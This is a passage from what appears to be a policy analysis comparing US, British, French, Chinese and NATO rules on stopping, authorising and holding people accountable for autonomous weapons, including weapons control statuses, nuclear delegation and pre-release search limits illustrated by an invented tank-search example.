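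A munition with no communications link could perhaps satisfy the French recommendations, but only if it kept to its first instructions or stopped. The command must define a framework for each mission, covering the target, the limits of space and time, other constraints and the rules of engagement, and the weapon must be unable to depart from it unless the chain of command intervenes. Even in an emergency, the chain of command must be told of the problem and explicitly approve any new framework. The committee applies the same principle between machines, so one weapon could not give another a mission outside the original framework without prior approval.

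France's official position is less clear. In a paper for the CCW talks, France (2021) held that humans must always define the mission's framework and "make critical decisions over the use of force". This could mean that a person must approve each attack on a truck, for example, or only that a person must decide to send the weapon into an area where every truck of that kind is a proper target. The committee, whose opinion France used as the basis for its guidance, would let a commander assign engagement to the machine, which favours the looser interpretation.

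NATO's principle of governability, one of six in its 2021 AI strategy, closely resembles the Pentagon's. It calls for the ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. It leaves open the same question about a munition in flight, and it is aimed at malfunctions. Read narrowly, it would not give a commander a way to stop a weapon that is working as intended, even if a family has just walked into the target building.

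### Testing China's definition

China's definition of the lethal autonomous weapons it would ban includes the inability to stop them. In April 2018 it gave the CCW experts five characteristics of these weapons, one of them "impossibility for termination", which Lawfare quotes as meaning that "once started there is no way to terminate the device". Days later its delegation called for a ban on such weapons but stressed that it would cover only their use, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), so states could still have developed them. On the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

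China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the five characteristics and attaches them to a class of "unacceptable" weapons:

- *Lethality:* the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- *Autonomy:* no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
- *Impossibility for termination:* nobody can end the operation once it has started.
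- *Indiscriminate killing:* the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- *Evolution:* it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposes that states consider prohibiting weapons that have *all five* characteristics, so a working abort function would be enough by itself to take a weapon outside the ban. For example, a munition that attacks anyone it meets and teaches itself new methods as it goes would lose the third characteristic if its makers added a reliable way to stop it, even though it would be just as indiscriminate as before. It would arguably lose the second too, because a person who can end the operation has some control over it.

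China's wording leaves a little room for another interpretation. It says that the characteristics "should include but not be limited to" these five, and that weapons with all of them "clearly" pose significant humanitarian risks, so whether weapons with only some of them do too might be open to argument. But if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding more would narrow the ban. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks, also describes the five as a package. Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons.

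The Harpy would fall outside China's ban even without an abort function. As IAI advertises it, the Harpy is lethal and needs nothing from its crew after launch, but it attacks only radars that match its profile, and it does not learn. A weapon that killed regardless of target would already be unlawful, because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. China's ban would therefore mostly cover weapons that armies may not use anyway and that few commanders would want, since they might attack friendly troops.

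A study quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* made much the same complaint, concluding that the definition sets an extremely high threshold for regulation. The Chinese delegates its researchers interviewed did not consider the definition narrow, given how fast the technology is advancing. They may be right about the technology, and an adaptive weapon is a more realistic prospect than it was in 2018. Such a weapon could meet the evolution requirement, but it would still need the other four characteristics to fall under the definition.

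A weapon can fall outside China's proposed ban and still not count as acceptable. According to the same working paper, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend them "at any time", and the weapons must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The indiscriminate munition with an abort function would violate the principle of distinction, and the Harpy could not be suspended if its crew has no link to it. Both would fall between the two categories, where China proposes neither a ban nor any particular regulation.

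"At any time" is the most demanding phrase in any of these documents. Taken literally, it would exclude munitions without links, and any munition whose link an enemy can jam unless it stopped attacking as soon as the link failed. The requirement is much weaker in practice, because China would let each country decide on its own measures and how to carry them out. For example, a weapon that shuts itself down when it loses contact might count as being under sufficient control.

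Later Chinese statements have not resolved this. China's *Working paper* (2025), dated November, supports continued talks on lethal autonomous weapons and refers to the country's earlier proposals on military AI. It offers no new definition and no rule on stopping a weapon.

### Who gives permission

None of the three governments' texts specifies what rank of officer must order each release. They give more detail on who approves a weapon for service, and the British approval system works quite differently from the American one.

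The Pentagon sends a weapon to senior officials because of its type. The British ministry goes by risk. A project team assesses how likely an AI system is to cause ethical harm and how bad the harm would be, and gives it an overall rating:

- "Critical" and "severe" projects go to the Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant in the ministry, or exceptionally to ministers.
- "Major" ones go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
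- "Moderate" and "minor" ones stay within the branch of defence that owns them, for instance one of the armed services.

The ministry gives special attention to AI with "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, but appears to require referral to its central AI policy unit only if the risk is high enough. A radar-hunting loitering munition would need senior review in the United States, but in Britain it might be reviewed by a minister or only within the service that wants it.

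This makes some sense, because a clumsy semi-autonomous weapon can be more dangerous than a well-bounded autonomous one, a difference the American categories would miss. The weakness is that the ministry bases the level of approval on *residual* risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. A team that is confident in its geographical limits can therefore lower its rating, and with it the seniority of the people who check those limits. Outsiders can't judge how often this happens, because the risk-assessment toolkit is in the second part of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with the ministry's research laboratory, says that part is not available to the general public.

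Approval also comes with limits on how the system may be used. For every agreed context, the British team must state where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible, and must review this when the context changes. If the system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must assess its effects on people in each one. A munition that crews normally steer by hand would therefore need a separate assessment for its autonomous mode. When Britain acquires AI developed abroad, a senior officer for responsible AI must be satisfied that it meets British policy, so a foreign government's approval is not enough.

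The British ministry promises to establish clearly who may order an attack whenever its forces deploy weapons with AI, and otherwise relies on its existing rules of engagement. The French committee explains that each operation order already sets out the chain of responsibility for opening fire, depending on the theatre, mission and surroundings. The committee keeps the principle that lower commanders should decide what they can, though it expects higher headquarters to want more say over such complex weapons. It leaves the command to set the degree of control for each piece of equipment and context.

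### Who is answerable

Both European texts require a person to be responsible for what the weapon does, but they assign that responsibility differently. Britain spreads it across many people. The ministry does not hold the operator solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour, and wants named individuals to be responsible for the other things that contribute to it, such as the accuracy of the training data. Under the 2022 policy, the designated duty holder (the person who manages the risk to life) should accept a system only if satisfied that they can exercise control commensurate with its risks.

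That would give one official grounds to refuse a munition without an abort function. It also means that, after a bad strike, the commander could blame the data, the data team could blame the testers, and the testers could blame the conditions on the day. The ministry's answer is to assign responsibilities in writing before anyone uses the system. This is sensible, but its success depends on how well someone foresaw the failure.

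According to the French committee, military leaders are accountable for the use of armed force under the authority of the president and the government. Using an autonomous weapon does not relieve the soldiers or the people who authorised it of responsibility, and the weapon is "a thing" and cannot bear it. The committee recommends mapping everybody involved and their duties, without trying to predict what a court would decide. It also admits that the cause of an incident can be hard to find in a weapon with many automated functions, and wants the armed forces to be able to investigate.

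NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Cove, an Australian Army website, presents the quoted phrase alongside the British and American wording. In its 2022 paper, China calls for those who develop and use the weapons to have comprehensive training and observe ethics and the law, but it names no one as answerable.

### How far the texts bind anyone

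JSP 936 is the only British, French or Chinese text here that gives direct orders to officials. Ministry staff have to comply where it says "must", while "should" marks recommended practice. But a covering note describes the rules as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Teams may also tailor requirements that a particular AI system cannot meet, if they assess and manage the added risk. For AI already in service, the ministry asks teams only to align with the rules as far as possible.

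The British rules have another gap because they apply only to AI. An old seeker that matches radar signals to a stored list might not count as AI, although the ministry would still have to review the weapon's legality and safety. The American directive covers autonomy in weapons whether or not it relies on AI.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* is a policy declaration that sits above those rules. In 2025, the United Kingdom was still presenting it to the UN as the basis of its approach. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026 because the ministry had committed to reviewing it at least every two years.

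The French opinion has the least formal force of the European texts. The French Defence Ethics Committee reports to the defence minister, as one of its members explains in War on the Rocks, and its recommendations do not become orders unless the ministry adopts them. On publication the ministry promised only to study the opinion carefully, ActuIA reported, though it condemned weapons that can change their own rules for using lethal force beyond the framework first set. The ministry then told the CCW talks that its guidance there drew on the committee's recommendations. The committee's later *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) deals with AI throughout the French armed forces.

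China's working papers are proposals to other states, so a Chinese officer who launched a weapon that nobody could suspend would break an order only if Chinese military regulations separately forbade it. NATO's principles are collective commitments that depend on each member putting them into its own rules. The British ministry describes its ethical principles as closely aligned with NATO's and reports that an alliance board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Certification could give the allies a common way to check one another's systems if the standard specifies what a weapon must do to count as governable.

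### Russia, Israel, Ukraine and India

Russia, Israel and Ukraine took positions on a treaty at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, but those positions are a poor guide to how they command their own weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing binding commitments (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023.

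The United States resists a treaty but still restricts its own forces, and its approval process is more elaborate than those of some governments that support one. A government may also support a treaty without having told its crews when they must keep a link open or who may order a release.

### The texts compared

| Text | Must a person be able to stop the weapon after release? | Who authorises it? | Who is answerable? | Is it binding? |
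|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only if it is an operator-supervised weapon; others may rely on limits set beforehand | Senior officials approve certain types before development and before fielding | Those who authorise, direct or operate it must use appropriate care | Yes, within the department; the deputy secretary can waive the senior review |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 (2024), with the 2022 policy | No general requirement; preset limits can count as human control | Level of approval depends on residual risk; no fixed rank for release | Named people throughout the system's life, not just the operator | JSP 936 binds ministry staff, but they can tailor it; the 2022 policy is declared |
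| French Defence Ethics Committee, opinion (2021) | "If necessary"; only the chain of command may cancel a mission | The command sets a framework for each mission; operation orders set out who may open fire | Military leaders, under the president and government; users stay responsible | No, it is advice to the minister; France drew on it at the CCW |
| China, working paper (2022) | Yes for "acceptable" weapons, "at any time"; a ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics | Not specified; each state chooses its own measures | Nobody named | No, it is a diplomatic proposal |
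| NATO, principles of responsible use (2021) | Members should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways; munitions in flight not specified | Left to members | Humans, with clear responsibility | A political commitment that members carry out themselves |

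## Deciding who may order the release

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the British and French texts name the rank of officer who may order the release of an autonomous weapon. Armed forces decide this as they do for other weapons. A senior commander holds engagement authority and delegates some of it in advance, under set conditions. This works fairly well when the authority passes to a crew, who can interpret the conditions as events unfold, but a munition in autonomous mode can apply only the conditions programmed into it.

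### How authority moves down the chain

In the United States, the president and the defence secretary head the chain of command. The secretary approves the standing rules of engagement, and a theatre commander who needs special rules for a mission can request them through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Lower-level commanders may add their own rules if these comply with the higher-level ones. The rules might, for example, forbid a pilot to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range or across a border.

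For air defence, DoD gives engagement authority to the joint force commander, who runs the operation in the theatre. That commander normally delegates it to an area air-defence commander, who can pass it to regional or sector commanders, and they can pass it to the ship or battery that fires. How far down the authority goes depends on the target. In the doctrine's example, the smallest short-range units decide whether to shoot at cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries decide about ballistic missiles, but decisions about enemy aircraft normally stay with the sector commander or higher. A ballistic missile leaves almost no time to ask a superior and has nobody on board, whereas an unidentified aircraft might be an airliner. Authority to fire the ground-based interceptors that defend the American homeland against ballistic missiles originates with the president rather than a theatre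 commander.

The doctrine also separates three powers. One officer may be authorised to identify a contact as hostile, another to *commit* a battery (to have it track the contact and prepare to fire), and a third to order the engagement. A theatre commander can delegate the first two powers to junior officers and keep the third, so that nobody widens a war by accident. A munition in autonomous mode identifies, commits and engages by itself, perhaps within seconds. Whoever orders its release therefore hands over all three powers at once, and probably ought to hold all three.

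Attacks on targets at sea or on land have their own approval levels. According to *JP 3-32*, the American joint doctrine on maritime operations, commanders write guidance in advance for targets that appear suddenly and may soon be gone. The guidance sets out which targets matter most, how much risk is acceptable and who must approve an attack. Separate lists restrict attacks on some targets and put others off limits.

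The level of command that approves strikes can change during an operation. In the Reagan Foundation's *Keynote Discussion* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he kept the decision on the first American strike on a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean, on 2 September 2025, at his own level because of its strategic implications. After a briefing of 20 or 30 minutes, his job was to say "Execute or don't execute". He passed the decision down after the first few strikes.

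That first approval also turned out to cover more than one attack. Hegseth stayed for about five minutes after the missile hit and then moved on to other work. A couple of hours later he learned that there had been a second strike, because survivors of the first "could still be in the fight". He said the second strike was well within Admiral Frank Bradley's authority and that he would have made the same decision. Critics dispute the legality of the whole campaign, and of the second strike in particular. People chose these targets, but how much one approval covers matters even more with an autonomous weapon, because a single approval may cover every attack the weapon makes until it runs out of fuel or ammunition.

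### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence commanders have a compact way of delegating in advance, the *weapons control status*, an order that sets how readily units may fire. American forces use three:

- *Weapons hold:* units may fire only in self-defence or when the proper higher authority orders it.
- *Weapons tight:* units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. This is the normal status.
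- *Weapons free:* units may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly under the rules of engagement.

A unit may fire on an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

The area air-defence commander sets the statuses and can delegate the power to do so. Different statuses can apply at the same time to different areas, to different weapons, or to ballistic missiles and aircraft. The US Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defending against drones, also allows separate statuses for different types of aircraft, so a brigade could be on weapons hold for helicopters and weapons tight for drones. The Army notes that giving lower units authority over drones speeds up their response but makes them more likely to shoot down friendly drones. It published a newer edition of the manual in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes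 ATP 3-01.81* (2025).

A status does not settle who decides whether to fire. Under *centralised control*, a battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each target. Under *decentralised control*, which is more common, the headquarters watches and steps in only when it has to, for instance to stop two batteries firing at the same aircraft or to protect a friendly one.

### An open sea and a city

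Suppose an American area air-defence commander has to protect both a fleet and a port city. The authorities have closed the airspace over a stretch of open sea to civilian traffic, so she declares weapons free there and delegates engagement authority to the ships' captains. Airliners and friendly helicopters still fly over the city, so she declares weapons hold there.

An aircraft that does not answer its radio now enters each area. At sea, the ship's crew checks for any sign that it is friendly, such as a coded transponder reply. If they find none and the rules of engagement permit an attack, the captain can fire without asking anyone. In the city, the officer in charge of a missile battery sees much the same thing on his screen but has to report it and wait for the sector commander to decide whether to order a shot.

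| Decision | Open sea, weapons free | City, weapons hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the status? | The area air-defence commander | The area air-defence commander |
| Who works out what the aircraft is? | The ship's crew | The battery's crew and the sector headquarters |
| Who decides whether to fire if nobody can identify it? | The ship's captain | The sector commander |
| Who decides whether to fire if it attacks the unit? | The ship's captain | The battery's officer, in self-defence |

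If the commander chose weapons tight for the sea, the captain would still decide, but would first need grounds for calling the aircraft hostile. Under all three statuses, somebody normally considers the particular aircraft before anyone fires at it. The area commander decides how much doubt to tolerate and leaves the doubtful cases to people who can see them.

### Command by negation

The US Navy delegates even more broadly. The senior officer commanding a naval force assigns the defence against aircraft, submarines and surface ships to separate subordinates. Each acts as required without delay and keeps the senior officer informed, and the senior officer steps in only to forbid an action. The Navy calls this *command by negation*, and allied navies call it "command by veto". It suits a fleet, which has to plan its responses beforehand because its ships are far apart and may face several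 threats at once.

How much freedom the Navy gives subordinates depends on the mission. According to *JP 3-32*, the senior officer keeps close control of power projection, which includes strikes on land, and of some operations to control the sea. Subordinates get the most freedom when countering threats to the force, where hesitation could lead to the loss of a ship.

Command by negation resembles having a human on the loop, since both treat silence as consent, but it does not transfer directly to autonomous weapons. A naval subordinate reports what he is doing, understands what his commander wants, and can ask whether an order still fits the situation. If he loses contact, he can still change his mind. When a munition attacks and its supervisor says nothing, it may be unable to tell whether the supervisor approves, has not noticed, or has lost the link. The Navy's restriction also matters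 because a munition hunting for targets ashore is power projection, for which the senior officer normally keeps close control even over experienced human subordinates.

### Could autonomous weapons use the same statuses?

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in The Blaze (2026) that commanders should set hold, tight and free for autonomous weapons as well. They could use the most permissive statuses only where targets are easy to tell from everything else. A commander could declare weapons free or tight in a war over the Taiwan Strait, where Thibeau expects little civilian traffic, but would declare weapons hold in central Tehran, where combatants and civilians share the streets.

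Thibeau's best argument is that a status is a decision "with a name and an owner", so someone can be held responsible for it. An investigator could find out who had declared weapons free much more easily than they could trace a mistake through an algorithm. Officers also know these terms already, so nobody would have to teach them a new system during a war.

The statuses define when a crew may fire at something it has identified, but not how to identify it. The crew relies on radios, procedures and its own judgement for that. For a munition under weapons tight, "identified as hostile" can mean only that its sensors have matched an object to a stored profile. The engineers who chose how close the match must be have therefore decided in practice what "tight" means, possibly years before the commander declares it. Two munitions from different manufacturers could both be on weapons tight and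 treat the same truck differently.

Weapons free would be worse, because air-defence planners devised it for the sky, where there are relatively few objects, airliners broadcast their identity and governments can close the airspace. Most things on land and at sea are neither friendly nor hostile, so a munition that applied the definition literally could attack a passing fishing boat that nobody had positively identified as friendly. The rules of engagement would still forbid that attack, and a ship's crew would know this, but the munition would need the prohibition in its software.

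The Taiwan Strait is also a weaker example than Thibeau suggests, because it is one of the world's busiest shipping routes. War would drive most merchant ships away, but some fishing boats and stragglers would probably remain, along with Taiwanese and allied warships. His general point about surroundings holds, since large warships are easier to recognise than fighters in a crowd, but his assumption that telling the ships apart would be "nearly trivial" is much more doubtful.

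Thibeau takes weapons hold for Tehran to mean that a person must authorise each attack. That rule is sensible for a city, but it effectively forbids autonomous mode there and leaves the munition useless if the enemy jams its link. It also omits the self-defence exception that he includes when he first defines the status. That exception lets a crew shoot back to save their own lives, but somebody would have to decide separately whether an uncrewed vehicle may shoot back to save itself.

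A change of status must also reach the weapon. American forces generally announce changes by voice or text chat rather than through the data links that connect their weapon systems. A battery's officer who hears "weapons hold" can stop at once, but a munition that nobody can reach would continue under the status in force at launch.

Thibeau expects the objection that commanders might choose the wrong status, and replies that the public already trusts them to make this choice for human crews, although it sometimes results in civilian casualties. But when a commander wrongly declares weapons free, a crew can still look at the aircraft and decline to fire, while every munition released under that order would repeat the commander's mistake.

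Existing air-defence practice suggests a partial remedy. Aegis warships and Patriot missile batteries can already identify aircraft automatically, with what DoD calls "no man in the loop". According to the doctrine, this can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification in very crowded skies, but it can also lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy by mistake. Under the same doctrine, the joint force commander should approve the settings for automatic identification together with the rules of engagement.

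Thibeau's proposal would be much stronger with a similar requirement. A commander who declared weapons tight for a type of munition would also have to approve its criteria for classifying a target as hostile, and know what else might meet them. "Tight" would then refer to a set of limits that somebody had examined. Without the requirement, the public mostly learns from the term that a commander has given permission, and rather little about what that permission covers.

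### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The statuses and command by negation are both designed for attacks that a person starts, even if a commander has approved them only in general terms. But the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 has a new chapter on the future that describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV.

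This could be command by negation with a machine in the subordinate's place, but the quoted passages are too vague to confirm it. Choosing targets involves many steps short of an attack, and an AI that "initiates actions" might be pointing a camera, proposing a target or firing. Someone "monitoring" the AI may have the authority and the means to stop it, or may just watch and write a report. Bloomberg's account mentions no rule on what rank of officer would monitor the AI or who would authorise it to begin.

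The doctrine also lacks the "unambiguous ethical guidelines" that it says are needed for the "serious moral and legal dilemmas" of relying exclusively on AI. It tells the armed forces to avoid depending too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Whatever tool they use, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. But if an AI starts an attack, a commander can be responsible for its timing only through having set the conditions beforehand or having failed to stop it.

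Outsiders cannot check the new edition's wording, because the latest public edition dates from 2018, although the Pentagon had also updated the doctrine in September 2024. A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the new edition has a chapter covering AI and puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm. But outsiders must interpret the chapter from a few quoted phrases, whose context only the reporters and officials have seen.

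### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned four-star command for drones and other autonomous systems, on 30 September 2026. Most of what officials have published describes an organisation that would build autonomous weapons and supply them to other commanders, although its name suggests that it would send them into battle itself.

The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to integrate the armed forces with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* likewise reports that the command would build and provide these systems across the armed forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) shows that when Hegseth talked about moving decisions closer to frontline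 units, he meant decisions about acquisition and funding.

Some details hint at a larger role for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its mission also includes delivering "persistent combat power". The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* describes it as a functional combatant command, meaning one with a worldwide task instead of a region. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up a component command. Combatant commands can direct forces in war, and the services usually provide those forces through component commands.

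Special Operations Command is probably the best guide, since Hegseth wants the new command to have similar powers over budgets and acquisition. It trains and equips special forces, but under American law the regional commander commands their missions unless the president or the defence secretary directs otherwise. Under that model, the new command would prepare a munition and its crew, and the commander in the Pacific or the Middle East would hold engagement authority and decide how far to delegate it. None of the published plans gives that authority to the new command.

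A supplier can still influence how people use a weapon, because it chooses the settings and trains the crews. Trials could also make it harder to separate supplying from fighting. Project Agincourt, the team preparing the new command, intends to test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. A combat trial of an autonomous weapon is also a real release, so somebody needs engagement authority for it. An officer whose job is to find out whether the weapon works may not be the best person to hold that authority.

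Congress could influence the result. The president can create the command if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation and its special budget powers may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a separate budget, service components and the authority to run operational tests. This command also sounds more like a supplier than a headquarters that would order attacks.

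### Nuclear weapons

With nuclear weapons, governments have the strongest reasons both to keep the decision at the top and to delegate it. A mistaken launch would be catastrophic, but an enemy's first strike might kill the leaders or cut them off before they could give an order.

During the Cold War, the United States dealt with this partly by delegating in advance. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorised air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft, and in 1957 he approved broader authority for certain senior commanders. Instructions from 1959, since declassified, let them use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of this arrangement. It resembled weapons control status in that the president set the conditions and an officer on the spot judged whether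 they applied.

The Soviet Union gave machines a larger role. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a strike destroyed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later explained that the leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it could not reach the General Staff, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Other accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was or could become, but Yarynich maintained that the Soviet leadership had considered a version without the officers and rejected it. If he was right, the system could transfer the authority to order a launch, but the officers still decided whether to use it.

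Britain still relies on advance instructions. Each prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of its nuclear-armed submarines, who are to open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it, or leave the choice to the commander.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out their decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments, and Russia joined neither. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 adds a little to them by making it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's current bill would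 ban AI from launch decisions.

These commitments still allow AI to help analyse warnings of an attack, which could influence a president who has only minutes to decide. But the three Western governments promised human involvement in carrying out a nuclear decision as well as in making it. Washington and London accept that a commander can exercise enough control over conventional weapons by setting limits and letting the weapon operate within them, but their promise makes that argument very hard to apply to nuclear weapons. The statement by Biden and Xi is vaguer, so a leader who had set the conditions for an automatic launch could claim to have controlled the decision.

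## Setting limits before release

Commanders routinely set conditions in advance for conventional weapons, and they have no other way to control a munition that nobody can reach after launch. Limits on its search area, flight time, targets and number of attacks reduce harm, as do conditions under which it must stop. How well these limits separate enemy tanks from civilian lorries depends mainly on what the commander knows about the area.

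### What each limit guards against

An *area* limit keeps the munition over ground that somebody has examined and reduces the number of objects its seeker encounters. It does not protect civilians inside the boundary, and it fails if the munition's position reading is wrong, which an enemy can cause by interfering with satellite navigation. Without a set boundary, only fuel limits how much ground the munition can cover. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, gives the example of the LOCAAS in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The LOCAAS, an American munition for hunting mobile missile launchers, could fly about 110 km and then search some 160 square km, or more if a shorter trip left it with extra fuel.

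A limit on *duration* reduces the risk that a weapon will attack on outdated information. After the commander checks the area, civilians can drive in and the enemy can drive out. A timer that starts at launch doesn't count the time between the last observation and launch. Even a short limit can be too long, because a bus could enter the area in the first minute.

A limit on *target type* confines the munition to objects that match a stored profile. This worked well for CAPTOR, an American naval mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic deep under water, and friendly crews knew where the mines were. On land, many more things look alike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), by the Dutch advisory councils on international affairs (AIV) and public international law (CAVV), gives the example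 of a weapon that recognises vehicles by heat and shape and might therefore attack a school bus. A profile also describes an object and not its situation, so a tank whose crew is trying to surrender still matches.

A cap on the number of attacks limits how many times a bad target profile can cause the same mistake, though it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. A loitering munition with one warhead can attack only once, so the important cap is the one on the whole group, since forty munitions with the same software can make the same mistake forty times. Decoys can also use up the permitted attacks before the munitions find a real target.

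Finally, a commander or designer can set *conditions that end the mission*, such as a fault or a departure from the planned area. These stop a munition that has gone wrong, but only if it can detect the problem. A munition that has miscalculated its position will not detect that it has left the planned area. An enemy who works out the condition can also trigger it. For example, if losing a radar's signal ends the mission, the radar crew can end it by switching off the radar.

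Article 36 warns about long flights, large areas, broad target profiles, and places where many things might match those profiles. The Dutch councils repeat this analysis.

### An invented example: tanks seen twenty minutes ago

The numbers in this example are invented. A reconnaissance drone spots ten enemy tanks and then loses sight of them. Munitions arrive to search for them 20 minutes later. At 30 km/h a tank can travel 10 km in that time, so the tanks may be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 km, which covers about 314 square km. (The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s searched on this principle. If it found no ship where it expected one, it covered the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch.)

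Suppose there are 0.5 civilian vehicles per square km that are similar enough to a tank for the seeker to examine, and that it wrongly matches 1% of them:

314 square km × 0.5 vehicles per square km × 0.01 ≈ 1.6 wrong matches

If there are enough munitions to attack everything that matches, the commander should expect to hit one or two civilian vehicles. The chance of hitting none is only about one in five. The commander could instead confine the search to a smaller circle around the last sighting:

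| Search radius | Area | Similar civilian vehicles | Expected wrong matches | Tanks inside, if they have spread out evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 314 square km | 157 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 5 km | 79 square km | 39 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 km | 28 square km | 14 | 0.14 | 0.9 |

A 3 km radius cuts the expected wrong matches by 91%, but if the tanks have spread out evenly, it also excludes 91% of the tanks, so the ratio stays at about six tanks for each wrong match.

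The smaller circle improves that ratio only if the commander has reason to think the tanks are in it. If the drone saw them turn towards a nearby wood, and eight of the ten are probably within 3 km, the munitions would find eight tanks with the same 0.14 wrong matches. If the tanks kept driving at full speed down a road, all ten are near the edge of the bigger circle, and searching the smaller one endangers civilians without finding any tanks.

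The result depends on several assumptions. The delay matters most because the area grows with the square of the delay. If the munitions arrived after 10 minutes, the full circle would shrink to 79 square km and the number of wrong matches to 0.4. If the search took another 20 minutes and the munitions followed the tanks outwards, the circle would grow to about 1,260 square km and the number of wrong matches to 6.3.

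The assumption that vehicles are evenly spread is also doubtful, since they gather on roads and in towns. A 3 km circle around a town with ten similar vehicles per square km would produce 2.8 wrong matches, more than a search of the whole countryside would.

The 1% is probably the least reliable number. The example treats each vehicle as a separate 1% chance of error, but a seeker might mistake one model of excavator for a tank every time and never mistake anything else, so the commander's real risk would depend on whether there is a building site in the area. The example also assumes that the seeker recognises every tank. Engineers can usually lower the false-match rate by requiring a closer match, but then the munition will pass over more real tanks, especially muddy or half-hidden ones.

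### When a target group stops being the one a person chose

The tank example also affects how the Pentagon would classify the weapon, because an attack on a "specific target group" that a person has selected counts as semi-autonomous. Work's clearest case is the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each one picks a vehicle for itself. Work argues that the bomb is semi-autonomous because Directive 3000.09 expressly allows a person to select a group and the weapon to destroy any member of it. Some readers of the directive think the bomb breaks the rules, because nobody chose the individual vehicles.

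He is right about the wording, and the result is sensible for the CBU-105. The bomb covers roughly 460 by 150 metres, and its submunitions attack within seconds. At the density in the example, an area that size would contain a similar civilian vehicle in only about one in thirty attacks. An order to attack "that column" is therefore practically the same as an order to attack "any armoured vehicle right here".

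Over 314 square km, they are very different orders. The circle might contain tanks from another battalion and 157 civilian vehicles. A munition that destroyed one of those tanks would probably have hit a lawful target, but nobody had selected that target, so the attack was autonomous and the weapon should have gone through senior review.

Losing sight of the tanks matters more than their movement. If a drone had followed all ten for the whole 20 minutes, they would still be the group the commander chose, even 10 km away. Without continuous tracking, a reasonable test is whether anything in the search area that matches the profile almost certainly belongs to the original group. A commander could apply this test by letting the approval lapse after, say, five minutes without a sighting, when the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 20 square km.

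Redefining the target as the whole area would not always be lawful either. As AIV and CAVV explained in 2015, the law of war forbids treating an area as a single target if it contains only a few scattered military targets among a concentration of civilians. If the tanks in a column have dispersed through a town, the officer who approved the attack on them cannot simply extend it to the whole town.

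### The Dutch case for control before release

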